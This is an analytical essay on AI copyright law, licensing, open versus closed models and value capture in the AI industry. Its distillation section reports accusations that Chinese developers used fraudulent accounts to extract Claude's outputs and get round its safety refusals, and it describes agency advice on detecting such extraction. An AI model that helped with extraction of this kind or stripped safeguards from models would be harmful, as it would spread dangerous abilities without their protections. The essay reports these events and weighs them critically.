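The pirated library was the expensive part for Anthropic, which agreed to pay $1.5 billion in a settlement that Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín approved on July 20, 2026. The law sets damages of $750 to $150,000 for each work that someone deliberately infringes. The settlement covers 482,460 books, so a jury could have awarded anything from $362 million to $72 billion. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) puts the payment at about $3,000 a book before lawyers' fees, and reports that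 owners had claimed 91.3 percent of the books by April. Books that nobody had registered with the Copyright Office in time get nothing. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports several appeals against the approval.

In return, the owners gave up claims about past copying and training but kept any claims about Claude's outputs and about Anthropic's conduct from August 25, 2025 onward. The ruling on training still stands, and an Anthropic lawyer said it "remains the law today", according to The Next Web's *Judge signs off on Anthropic’s $1.5bn book piracy settlement*. But a trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts, and the settlement ended the case before any appeals court could review it.

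The $3,000 per book also pays for piracy, not training. Under Alsup's ruling, a developer may buy one copy of each book and scan it. If used copies cost $10 each, half a million books would cost about $5 million before scanning, roughly 1/300 of the settlement, and authors would earn nothing from those sales.

### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

The first federal appeals court to rule on AI training and fair use decided against the developer, Ross Intelligence, on September 29, 2026. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a database lawyers use to search court opinions. Thomson Reuters's editors write headnotes, short summaries of each point of law in an opinion. Ross, a start-up, wanted to train a search engine that would answer a lawyer's question with passages from opinions. It asked for a licence and Thomson Reuters refused, according to Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025).

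Ross then paid the company LegalEase to write about 25,000 memos. Each memo contained a legal question and four to six passages from court opinions, labelled from "great" to "irrelevant", so that the program could learn which passages answer which questions. The writers based thousands of the questions on Westlaw headnotes. In his *Memorandum Opinion*, the trial judge, Bibas (2025), reversed his 2023 ruling, which had left fair use to a jury, and found that Ross had infringed 2,243 headnotes.

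The appeals court agreed. Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote for the panel in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* that the headnotes had the small amount of creativity that copyright requires, and that Ross "aspired to be a direct competitor" by using them for a very similar purpose. Ross had advertised itself as a replacement for Westlaw, and some law firms had switched. Ross argued that training was a new use, but the court called it "minimally transformative at best", as quoted in TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial...* (2026), because training was only a step towards a product that did the same job as Westlaw.

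In *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, Mills (2026) turns this into a general rule and wrongly reports that the court affirmed *Bartz*, a California case outside its territory. The opinion is much narrower. Montgomery-Reeves called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and noted that Ross's system "was not a generative AI", since it returned only existing passages from opinions. The ruling binds federal trial courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the Virgin Islands. A chatbot that learned from billions of documents and replaces none of them in particular has a much better argument about the purpose of its copying than Ross had.

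The court's reasoning about the market is the part of the ruling most likely to matter in other cases. In a passage that Mills quotes, the judges saw a "rapidly developing" market in licences to train AI on headnotes, and they gave weight to Thomson Reuters' use of the headnotes to train its own products. Alsup and Chhabria had refused to count the loss of such licensing income. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, writing for a group that represents copyright owners, expects other courts to adopt the reasoning. If they do, every licensing deal between a publisher and a developer becomes evidence against developers who have not paid.

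Critics object to an earlier step. Under the merger doctrine, copyright does not protect the wording of an idea that can be stated in only a few ways, because protecting the wording would give someone the idea itself. Authors Alliance, a nonprofit for authors who want their work widely read, argues in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the judges got merger wrong. Though the objection would be much weaker for novels, it has some force for headnotes because Westlaw tells its editors to generally follow the court's own language, which nobody owns.

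### Text and data mining in Europe

European law deals with AI training through a copyright exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. A 2019 directive lets research organisations copy works they can lawfully access for scientific research. Everyone else, including companies, may also copy such works for mining unless the owner has reserved that right, which for online works must be done in a machine-readable form. The default therefore favours developers, since owners must act to object. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has also required developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting these reservations and to publish a summary of their training data. British law is stricter and exempts only non-commercial research. In 2024 the government proposed an exception similar to the European one, which writers and musicians strongly opposed.

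GEMA, the society that had fought home taping sixty years earlier, sued OpenAI over nine German songs whose lyrics ChatGPT reproduced in answer to simple requests. In November 2025, a regional court in Munich held that the model had memorised the lyrics and that its weights therefore contained copies of them. The exception covers copies that a developer makes in order to analyse a text, but the court held that it did not cover a model that had memorised the text.

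A week earlier, the High Court in London had reached the opposite conclusion in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, holding that an image generator's weights were not an infringing copy because they did not store the pictures. The two courts had different evidence, since GEMA could show that the model in the Munich case reproduced the same words. Whether weights contain copies matters a lot for open-weight models because, on the Munich court's view, anyone who shares the file may be distributing the lyrics.

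### Blocked crawlers and charges per visit

Website owners are already trying to limit the copying of their pages, without waiting for the courts. Developers gather web text with crawlers, programs that visit pages and copy them. Owners can ask developers to keep a crawler off a site by naming it in a file called robots.txt, but developers can ignore the request.

*Consent in Crisis* (2024), by Shayne Longpre, Robert Mahari and colleagues, measured the first wave of websites refusing AI crawlers, using 14,000 domains that supplied three public training datasets. Between 2023 and 2024, robots.txt files blocked crawlers from about 5 percent of the text in one of the datasets, C4, and from 28 percent of the text from its most actively maintained sources, such as news sites. Terms of service restricted 45 percent of C4. Many sites blocked nonprofit crawlers as well as commercial ones, so the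 refusals also affected archives and academic researchers.

More sites have refused AI crawlers since then. The Register reported that BuiltWith, a firm that tracks the technology websites use, found about 5.6 million sites refusing OpenAI's training crawler in December 2025, up from 3.3 million in July. Crawlers also seem to be complying less often. TollBit, which sells crawlers access to websites and so has an interest in the matter, found that about 13 percent of AI crawlers' requests ignored robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, up from 3 percent at the end of 2024.

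Cloudflare, which carries traffic for about a fifth of the world's websites, made it easier for sites to keep out AI crawlers. In July 2025 it began blocking them by default on new customers' sites. It also started testing a system in which a site sets a price per page, the server asks the crawler for payment, and Cloudflare collects the money. At a tenth of a cent a page, a billion pages would cost $1 million, a small expense for a large developer. Because Cloudflare runs the system, it may end up with some of the income, as app stores do.

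Sites have less power over Google. In 2025 Google used one crawler for both ordinary search and the AI summaries above the results, so a publisher that blocked the crawler to stay out of the summaries would also disappear from search.

Getting past a website's technical blocks could also break a separate law. Mills reports that Canadian news publishers sued Anthropic in October 2026, accusing it of scraping their sites and getting round technical protections on them. Under the *World of Warcraft* ruling, breaking an access lock violates the DMCA even without infringement, so fair use may be no defence if judges decide that a crawler that evades a block has broken such a lock.

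### Who gains when data costs money

Developers have bought licences while arguing in court that they do not need them. Press reports and court papers give some of the prices.

| Deal | Price |
|---|---|
| News Corp and OpenAI, 2024 | More than $250 million over five years |
| Reddit and Google, 2024 | About $60 million a year |
| *New York Times* and Amazon, 2025 | $20 million to $25 million a year |
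| HarperCollins and Microsoft, 2024 | $5,000 a book for three years, half to the author |
| *Bartz* settlement, 2026 | About $3,000 a book, before fees |

Creators argue that developers pay for chips, power and staff and should pay for text too, especially when the product competes with the people who wrote it. The Copyright Office largely agreed in a draft report of May 2025. It concluded that some training would be fair use, but that commercial use of vast numbers of works to make competing material goes beyond established fair use, particularly when the developer obtained the works illegally. It preferred to let a licensing market grow before Congress intervened.

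Some evidence supports their argument about incentives. Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs (2024), in *Large Language Models Reduce Public Knowledge Sharing on Online Q&A Platforms*, found that activity on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, fell by about 25 percent in the six months after ChatGPT appeared, compared with similar Russian and Chinese sites whose users had less access to ChatGPT. So AI can shrink the supply of the material it learned from. But the people who stopped posting were unpaid volunteers, and a fee to the site's owner would not obviously have brought them back.

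Others worry that only the richest developers could afford to pay. Licensing half a million books at HarperCollins's price would cost $2.5 billion, more than training a frontier model. Even a bill the size of the *Bartz* settlement would be 15 percent of a year's revenue for a developer that earns $10 billion, and fifteen times the annual revenue of one that earns $100 million. Companies that already hold their users' posts and videos, such as Google and Meta, would need to buy less than a newcomer.

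An owner may also refuse to sell at any price, particularly to a rival, as Ross found. A group of newer legal research companies backed Ross on appeal in the *Brief of Amici Curiae Next-Generation Legal Research and Technology Platforms* (2025). In 1909, Congress feared that Aeolian would similarly keep the best songs from other makers of piano rolls.

Free data would still leave small developers at a disadvantage, since the leading developers spend far more on chips and researchers than on text. How much licensing favours incumbents depends mostly on the form of the fee. A lump sum takes a larger share of a small firm's revenue, while a royalty on revenue takes the same share from every firm. In December 2025 an Indian government committee proposed letting developers train on any lawfully accessed work without asking, in return for a royalty on their revenue paid to a central body. As with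 the two-cent fee for songs, owners would receive an income but could not refuse permission, and someone would still have to set the rate and divide the money.

Small creators would get little if licensing fees were divided among all the works used to train AI. If $1 billion a year went equally to 500,000 books, each would get $2,000. If it went equally to a billion web pages, each would get a dollar. Private deals avoid this problem by leaving small creators out, because a developer can negotiate with News Corp but not with every blogger. So far, the gains from licensing have gone mainly to owners of large catalogues.

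### Copyright in what AI produces

In the United States, nobody owns the copyright in a work that AI made alone. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tried to register a picture called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise* and named his program, the Creativity Machine, as its author. The Copyright Office refused, and a federal appeals court upheld the refusal in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025). The court reasoned that the copyright statute usually bases the term on the author's lifetime, lets heirs inherit the right, and requires the owner's signature to transfer it, none of which makes sense for a machine. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026.

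The court did not decide how much a person has to contribute, because Thaler had told the Copyright Office that the machine worked alone. The Office addressed that question in a January 2025 report on whether AI output can have copyright. It concluded that writing a prompt, however detailed, is not enough with present tools, because the same prompt can produce many different results and the user does not control which. People can own what they add, such as their own text, their changes to the output, or their choice and arrangement of the pieces. The Office had applied the same reasoning in 2023 to a comic book, *Zarya of the Dawn*. The author kept her rights in the words and the layout, but not in the pictures, which Midjourney, an image generator, had made.

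Other countries have different rules on copyright in AI output. In 2023 a Beijing court recognised a user's copyright in an AI-generated image after looking at how he had chosen and adjusted his prompts. British law gives computer-generated works 50 years of protection and treats the person who arranged for their creation as the author.

Under the American rule, the supply of legally free material grows very fast, because a picture made by AI alone enters the public domain immediately, while William Faulkner's *As I Lay Dying* took 95 years. In November 2025 the music service Deezer was receiving more than 50,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, about a third of all new music sent to it, but they drew only about 0.5 percent of listening.

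The usual reason for copyright is also weaker for AI-generated work. Suppose AI can write a novel as good as a publisher's for $1 instead of $60. Without copyright, copiers push the price to zero and the first seller loses the $1 spent producing it. An advertiser or hobbyist might accept that loss, so such novels could keep appearing. The case for protection is stronger where people put much of their own work into the result, and they can already own what they contributed.

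The freedom to copy works that no person made is hard to use in practice, because AI output carries no reliable mark. Someone who copies a picture believing that AI made all of it may find that a person drew part of it. Applicants for copyright registration must disclose AI-generated parts that are more than trivial, but few works are ever registered, so sellers have a reason not to disclose their use of AI.

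Companies can restrict AI output in other ways. They can keep AI-written programs secret, or let customers use them only through a website. Some AI developers' terms forbid customers to train rival models on the answers. Open-source programmers have fewer options because copyleft works only if somebody owns the copyright. A company may therefore take a program written entirely by an AI, improve it and keep the new source code closed.

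### Scores on the five measures

| Measure | Published works as training data, compared with 2022 | Work made by AI alone, compared with human work |
|---|---|---|
| Scope and length of legal rights | Unsettled in the United States; in the EU, owners can opt out | Much looser in the United States, with no copyright at all |
| Contract terms | Tighter: more sites forbid AI use in their terms | Depends on the developer's terms of service |
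| Technical controls | Tighter: blocked crawlers and charges per visit | Little difference |
| Enforcement | Much tighter: dozens of lawsuits and a $1.5 billion settlement | Nothing to enforce under copyright |
| Access and price | Narrower for researchers and small developers; large ones can pay | Free to copy, though people often cannot tell which works qualify |

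## Are AI models being closed off or given away?

Many AI developers train on other people's published work but forbid customers to train rival models on the answers they buy. Others let anyone download their trained models for free. Both kinds spend heavily on training and almost nothing on each extra copy of a model, so cost alone cannot explain their different choices.

### What closed developers keep

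OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their best models secret. Customers send questions over the internet and pay by the token, so they never hold a copy to resell, lend or unlock. The terms of service forbid using the answers to build competing models. Anthropic does not sell access to its model Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere, and gives national security as the reason in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026).

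Developers also withhold or summarise the intermediate reasoning their models write to reach an answer. The Bank of Italy economist Taboga (2026) explains in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* that they do this because the reasoning would be the most useful material for training a rival.

Developers keep some finished models private for a time. In 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 for about nine months, saying it feared misuse. Competition may also affect when models are released. In July 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 a few days after Kimi K3, a strong Chinese model, appeared. Some commentators suspect that American developers hold models in reserve for such moments, but Taboga notes that no public evidence confirms this.

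### Why give a model away?

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot take them back. Anyone with enough chips can run the model, change it and sell access to it, within the terms of its licence. Most of these developers publish only the weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable releases, none of which included the information about training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

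Some companies publish weights to help sell something else. Alibaba gives away its Qwen models and charges companies to run them on its cloud. Other clouds can host Qwen, so Alibaba's advantage is modest. Nvidia is better placed, because the Nemotron models it gives away need chips, and it is the main supplier. Nvidia gains from free models as the device maker gained from a free text.

A free model can also hurt a competitor, as good free novels hurt publishers. A company that makes its money elsewhere could do this without losing much revenue itself. Meta, which earns most of its money from advertising, published its Llama models while OpenAI was selling access to its own. In April 2026 Meta introduced Muse Spark without publishing the weights. OpenAI had moved slightly the other way in August 2025, releasing the gpt-oss models under a permissive licence while keeping its best models closed.

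Chinese developers have a further reason to release their models, because foreign customers worry that Chinese law requires companies to cooperate with state intelligence. A customer that runs a released model on its own computers sends no data to the developer, although it still has to check the model for hidden risks.

Governments have their own reasons to want open weights. Grogan (2026) argues in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that a government holding a model's weights does not depend on a vendor that could change its policy or withdraw the service. China supports its developers with state investment funds and vouchers for computing power, though Taboga warns against attributing any one model's low price simply to subsidies. In the United States, a bill that Congress advanced in September 2026 would promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according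 to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

### When openness pays

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, treat openness as a matter of degree, since a developer can publish anything from documentation to the model's weights. In their economic model, a second company, such as the maker of a coding assistant, adapts the developer's AI model for its own customers. A rival developer enters in the next period, and the second company decides whether to switch.

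Publishing more makes the first developer's model easier to adapt, so the company uses it more. But some of what the developer publishes, such as tools and settings, also makes the rival's model easier to adapt. Experience with the first model discourages switching, because the company would lose some of what it has learned about that model's quirks. The best amount for the developer to publish depends on how much this experience is worth.

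| Value of experience with the model | Fee | Openness | Next period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low ("Harvest") | High | Full | The company switches to the rival |
| Middling ("Defend") | High | Restricted | The company stays |
| High ("Dominate") | Low | Greater, but still partial | The company stays |

A law requiring full openness could therefore backfire. A developer in the bottom row keeps its fee low because it expects to earn from the company later. If full disclosure makes the rival too attractive, the developer can no longer expect that income, so it raises its fee at once and the company adapts the model less. Xu and colleagues call this an openness trap when the immediate loss exceeds the later gain from making the rival's model easier to adapt.

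The trap can disappear if experience carries over from one model to another. Programmers on OpenRouter switch models quickly, which suggests that much of their experience does. The theory also assumes that the developer can charge its fee however open the developer is. This is realistic for published documentation, but not for weights under a permissive licence, which any other host can offer without paying the developer. The theory therefore explains how much a closed developer discloses better than it explains why Alibaba gives Qwen away.

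### How far behind are the free models?

The machine-learning researcher Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted how many days open-weight models took to match closed models' scores. On December 3, 2026, the lag was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo.

Other measurements give a similar or longer lag. The research group Epoch AI (2026) found that the lag had averaged four months since January 2026, and reported in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that it had widened slightly since the previous October. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the lag at six to seven months for cybersecurity skills. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, gives four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten on tests with private ones. Developers can train on public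 questions, even by accident, so the private tests are probably the better guide.

A three-month lead is useful because the typical frontier version loses half its share of OpenRouter's revenue in about that time. But Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that two free Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3, can now handle many of the coding tasks that brought Anthropic most of its growth.

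### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer puts many questions to a strong model, the teacher, and trains a weaker one, the student, on the answers. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions.

Training a model on the answers of another developer's model resembles copying because the second developer avoids part of the fixed cost. If each answer is 2,000 tokens long and the price is $15 per million tokens, 16 million answers cost $480,000, compared with $100 million or more to train a frontier model. The second developer still needs its own starting model, chips and staff, and it pays for the answers, unlike someone who copies a novel.

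Distillation trains a student model on a teacher model's answers without copying the teacher's weights, which remain secret. It is similar to rewriting a program after studying what it does, as AI tools now do with copyleft software. Copyright gives the teacher's owner little protection because purely AI-written answers cannot be copyrighted in the United States. Owners therefore rely on contracts and on detecting customers who break them.

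Nobody has settled how well distillation works. Taboga gives two reasons for doubt. One is that the best training material, the reasoning, is increasingly hidden. The other concerns long tasks. If a student has a small chance ε of departing from the teacher's path at each step, independently of the other steps, the chance of at least one departure in *T* steps is

1 − (1 − ε)^*T*

With an error rate (ε) of 1 percent per step, the chance of at least one error is about 10 percent over 10 steps and 63 percent over 100. A student trained only on the teacher's successes has no examples of how to recover from an error, whereas a model trained by reinforcement learning has practised recovering, because it is rewarded for good results on its own attempts.

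This objection is weaker if the student's developer uses the teacher for more than answers to imitate. Anthropic says that some of the requests it traced had Claude grade other answers, and that developers also collect large numbers of new tasks for reinforcement learning. A student trained this way does practise on its own mistakes. Taboga himself calls the question open, and public research has not yet shown how much of any Chinese model's ability came from distillation.

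### The accusations

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed the campaigns to the developers "with high confidence" based on account and network data that outsiders cannot check. In July a White House official accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3, as Johnson (2026) reported in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*.

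On September 8, the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI named six companies in a joint cybersecurity advisory (2026).

| Company | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic | Period and models, according to the agencies |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Since at least late 2024, for R1 and V3 |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Since at least mid-2025, for Kimi K2 and K3 |
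| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Late 2025, for M2 |
| Alibaba | Not named | Late 2025, for Qwen |
| StepFun | Not named | Late 2025 to early 2026, for Step 4 |
| Z.AI | Not named | By mid-2026 |

The agencies say that distillation is the core of these companies' strategy and that the Chinese government probably knew. They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of data acquired through distillation. They advise American developers to look for suspicious usage patterns, share what they find, and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers.

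Parts of the advisory are inconsistent. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and those two models came out that August and September. Their answers could have helped train later DeepSeek models but not the original R1. The advisory's list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI gives away under a licence that permits such use. These problems don't show that the companies are innocent, but they are a reason to want more evidence for the claim that distillation is the core of their work. DeepSeek accounts for less than 1 percent of the exchanges in Anthropic's figures.

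China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the advisory the next day. It argued that distillation is a neutral technique that American companies also use, and that calling it an attack is a double standard. Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that the ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington acts against Chinese companies. Taboga reports that Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied using such data for Kimi K3.

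### House bill 8283

Representative Bill Huizenga introduced House bill 8283, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, on April 15, 2026. It would make the government identify foreign organisations that carry out a "model extraction attack", meaning unauthorised use of a closed American model to build or improve another. As introduced, the bill requires at least one of three further facts:

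- the organisation got round access controls;
- it used false or unauthorised credentials;
- it broke terms of service that specifically forbid training other models on the outputs.

The State Department would complete a first assessment within 180 days and publish a list of offenders. The President could freeze their property in the United States. If offenders continued, a committee of officials would also vote on adding them to the Entity List, which restricts what American companies may export to them.

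The third condition would let the government use sanctions to enforce a private contract. Because the developer writes the terms and can change them at any time, it would help decide which foreign companies the government may punish. The bill's definition also covers any foreign organisation that conducts such an attack, not only Chinese ones. A French company that trained on ChatGPT's answers in breach of OpenAI's terms could be covered, but an American company that did the same would not be.

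Maldonado (2026), in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, supports the bill but objects to its reliance on terms of service. She would limit the bill to deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction. She also wants the government to publish a summary of its evidence against each company it lists, and to explicitly protect academic research, security testing and open-source development.

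The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on April 22, a week after its introduction (Just Security, *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, 2026). It approved the amended text 43 to 0, according to The Lobby (2026), a site that tracks legislation. The full House has not passed the bill, and in mid-November Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging Congress to do so. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found that by October the government had put no Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation.

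A milder bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, followed in October. It would have the government's standards institute, NIST, write voluntary guidance against distillation by organisations from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the sharing that open models depend on.

### Theft or learning?

One of that bill's sponsors, Representative Pat Harrigan, makes the usual case for exclusive rights. In Johnson's *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026), he says that staying ahead is "incredibly expensive" for American companies and that rivals can follow six to twelve months behind for 5 to 10 percent of the cost. If he is right, copying could discourage companies from building new models, just as it could discourage novelists from writing new books. But American companies have kept investing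 through two years of alleged distillation, so no such effect is visible yet.

Anthropic also makes a safety argument against distillation. It trains Claude to refuse help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and expects a model distilled from Claude to gain its abilities without those refusals. The worry is reasonable, but it applies to any capable model that anyone can download and alter, distilled or not.

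The third argument concerns US restrictions on exporting advanced chips to China. The advocacy group FDD Action (2026) calls distillation a loophole because it lets Chinese developers obtain abilities that they lack the chips to develop. Anthropic argues that observers have wrongly taken China's progress as proof that the restrictions fail. Anthropic competes with these developers and has long supported the restrictions, so it has an interest in that interpretation.

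Critics reply that American developers built their models on other people's work. Johnson points out that writers, artists and news organisations are suing them for training without permission or payment. One difference is that distillers have usually accepted terms that forbid distillation, while a developer that copied a novel had no agreement with the novelist. But many websites' terms also forbid AI training, and developers argue in court that they need no permission. If learning from published text is fair, it is hard to explain why learning from purchased answers is theft, unless the theft is the use of false accounts. Maldonado's version of the bill follows that reasoning.

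### Two releases and the stock market

Taboga compared how share prices moved when two Chinese models came out, DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 and Kimi K3 eighteen months later. Both performed nearly as well as the best closed models, and their developers offered the weights to everyone. R1 cost $2.19 per million output tokens, against $60 for OpenAI's o1-preview. Kimi K3 cost $15, against $30 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but it used more tokens, so running a standard set of tests on it cost only 29 percent less.

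He chose the days when, according to market commentary, investors reacted, and measured the price change from the first day's close to the last day's.

| | DeepSeek R1, January 24–27, 2025 | Kimi K3, July 15–17, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 index | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | No data | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI (Z.AI) | No data | −35.1% |

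The American market as a whole fell equally both times, but different companies lost the most. Taboga thinks R1 suggested that good models could be made at a lower cost. If a model that good needed so little computing, the world would need fewer chips than investors had assumed. Kimi K3 instead suggested stronger competition, and it hurt companies that sold similar models and little else. Alibaba's shares barely moved, although it also makes open-weight models, because it has a cloud business and many other products.

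He does not claim that the releases caused the falls. Companies were reporting earnings in both periods, and in July 2026 investors were also revaluing chip makers while the war between the United States and Iran flared up again. There are only two cases, and the contrast between them is weaker than it looks because MiniMax and Zhipu had no share price in January 2025, so nobody can say how far R1 would have pushed them down.

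Taboga concludes that free models move rents from one layer of the industry to another rather than eliminating them. Customers buy a service that includes software around the model, chips to run it, support and someone to hold liable, none of which comes with the weights. Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions within days of releasing Kimi K3 because it could not meet demand. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion to $82 billion in the year to April 2026, despite investors' fears about R1.

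His figures for OpenRouter support the same conclusion. The share of the marketplace's tokens going to closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 64 percent in January 2025 to 23 percent in July 2026, but their weekly use grew nearly fortyfold, from 0.34 trillion to 13.2 trillion tokens. Their share of tokens also understates their share of spending. In 2025, closed models on OpenRouter cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens and open ones $0.23. At those prices, and counting all other models as open, the closed models' 23 percent of tokens would have brought in about 70 percent of spending.

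This is good evidence that free models have not yet wiped out the income of closed ones. It is weaker evidence about rent, because revenue and share prices do not show how much a company earns above its costs, and the closed developers' costs are very large. Taboga also accepts that a company that depends too heavily on selling its model could lose its margins before it builds anything else to sell.

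### Scores on the five measures

| Measure | Closed models, compared with closed programs that customers install | Open-weight models, compared with closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Scope and length of legal rights | Looser: no American copyright in purely AI-written answers, though House bill 8283 would add sanctions | Same law, but the owner gives up most of its control |
| Contract terms | Tighter: no training of rival models, and no sales in some countries | Much looser, depending on the licence |
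| Technical controls | Tighter: customers never hold the weights, and developers hide the reasoning | None once someone has downloaded the file |
| Enforcement | Tighter: developers close accounts and governments name companies, but no sanctions so far | Rare |
| Access and price | Open to most people who can pay, at prices that fall for a given ability | Free to download and cheaper to use, but roughly three to ten months behind |

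## Who is likely to capture the value from advanced AI?

A law firm that uses AI pays a developer such as Anthropic, which pays a cloud company for computing. The cloud company buys chips from Nvidia, which pays the Taiwanese company TSMC to make them. The law firm may keep what it saves or pass it on to its clients. Each company in the chain can keep some of the gain only while its customers have no better alternative.

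| Candidate | Why it might keep the gain | What could take the gain away |
|---|---|---|
| Chip makers | Few firms can design or make the best chips | New factories, rival designs, weaker demand |
| Cloud companies | They own the data centres and shares in some developers | Developers that cannot pay for the computing they ordered |
| Model developers | The best model, for a few months | Rivals, free models and the cost of the next model |
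| Firms that use AI | Know-how and records that rivals lack | Rivals that learn to use the same models |
| Users | Competition pushes prices towards cost | Market power, or the loss of their own income |

In *Three theses on AI value capture* (May 2026), the economists Garicano and Saa-Requejo argue that the gains from AI will go to chip makers and to firms that use AI, rather than to developers, because developers cannot lock in their customers, chip makers face very little competition, and most organisations are not held back by the lack of a cleverer model.

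### Can developers hold on to their customers?

A company can switch AI models by changing a setting, whereas people stay on Facebook because their friends are there. The company also keeps the data it used to adapt a model to its work. If the leading developers raised prices together, many customers could move to slightly weaker open-weight models. In May, the most used Chinese model, MiniMax M2.5, cost $1.15 per million output tokens, compared with $25 for Claude Opus 4.6.

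Developers cannot easily stop spending. Garicano and Saa-Requejo cite an estimate that the cost of training a frontier model has grown 2.4 times a year since 2016. At that rate, a training run that costs $500 million would cost $6.9 billion three years later. They see the same problem at EMI, which spent its earnings from the CT scanner on trying to stay ahead and still had to be rescued.

An AI developer might still pull ahead of its rivals if its models improve with use. Google beat Microsoft at search this way, because more searches gave it better results, which attracted more searches. The same might happen in coding, but in most other fields contracts stop developers from training on their customers' data.

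The best evidence since then comes from Anthropic, which plans to sell shares to the public and filed its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on November 17. Fortune (2026) gives the first two revenue figures below. *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) gives the third, and *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) gives the fourth and the last two results. Operating profit is what remains of revenue after the costs of running the business, including research.

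| Quarter | Anthropic's revenue | Operating result |
|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | $0.8 billion | Loss |
| January–March 2026 | $4.7 billion | Loss |
| April–June 2026 | $11.6 billion | $974 million profit |
| July–September 2026 | $17.0 billion | $567 million loss |

Anthropic's revenue grew more than twentyfold in 15 months, although customers could switch at any time to models that cost a small fraction as much. Free models therefore did not keep Anthropic's prices close to theirs. They limit what a developer can charge only to the extent that buyers think they are good enough, and many programmers evidently did not.

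The profits fit Garicano and Saa-Requejo's argument better. Anthropic made a profit of about 8 cents per dollar of revenue in the second quarter and a loss of about 3 cents per dollar in the third. Rijo blames the loss on the $5 billion spent on short-term computing, which was 29 cents per dollar of revenue.

An operating loss does not prove that competition has reduced a developer's margins. Anthropic has to charge the cost of training its next model against this quarter's revenue, so it can make a good margin on each answer and still report a loss. Its much larger net loss is even weaker evidence of this, because about $80 billion of it arose when the company had to revalue some notes as its share price rose (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). Anthropic took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of the year.

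Anthropic still has to recoup its spending on computing. It has committed $895.4 billion, according to Rijo, which is about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Williams calculates that recouping such spending will require annual revenue of hundreds of billions of dollars. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) describes the slowdown. Revenue multiplied by about 2.5 between the first and second quarters and by about 1.5 between the second and third.

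Anthropic is also only one developer, and probably not a typical one. OpenAI reportedly spends well over a dollar for each dollar it earns (Wossnig, 2026, *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*).

### How concentrated is the market for models?

In *Artificial Intelligence markets*, the OECD, a research body for mostly rich countries, finds a good deal of competition among AI developers. The number of companies making language models for work such as reasoning and coding rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026. Over three years, the number offering the best quality available at some price rose from 2 to 8, and models usually stayed in that position for only a few months. Quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80 percent between January 2024 and April 2026.

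The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures market concentration by adding up the squares of all firms' percentage shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000 and ten equal firms score 1,000. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) reports that the index for language models fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, and concludes that the market is correcting itself and regulators have less reason to hurry.

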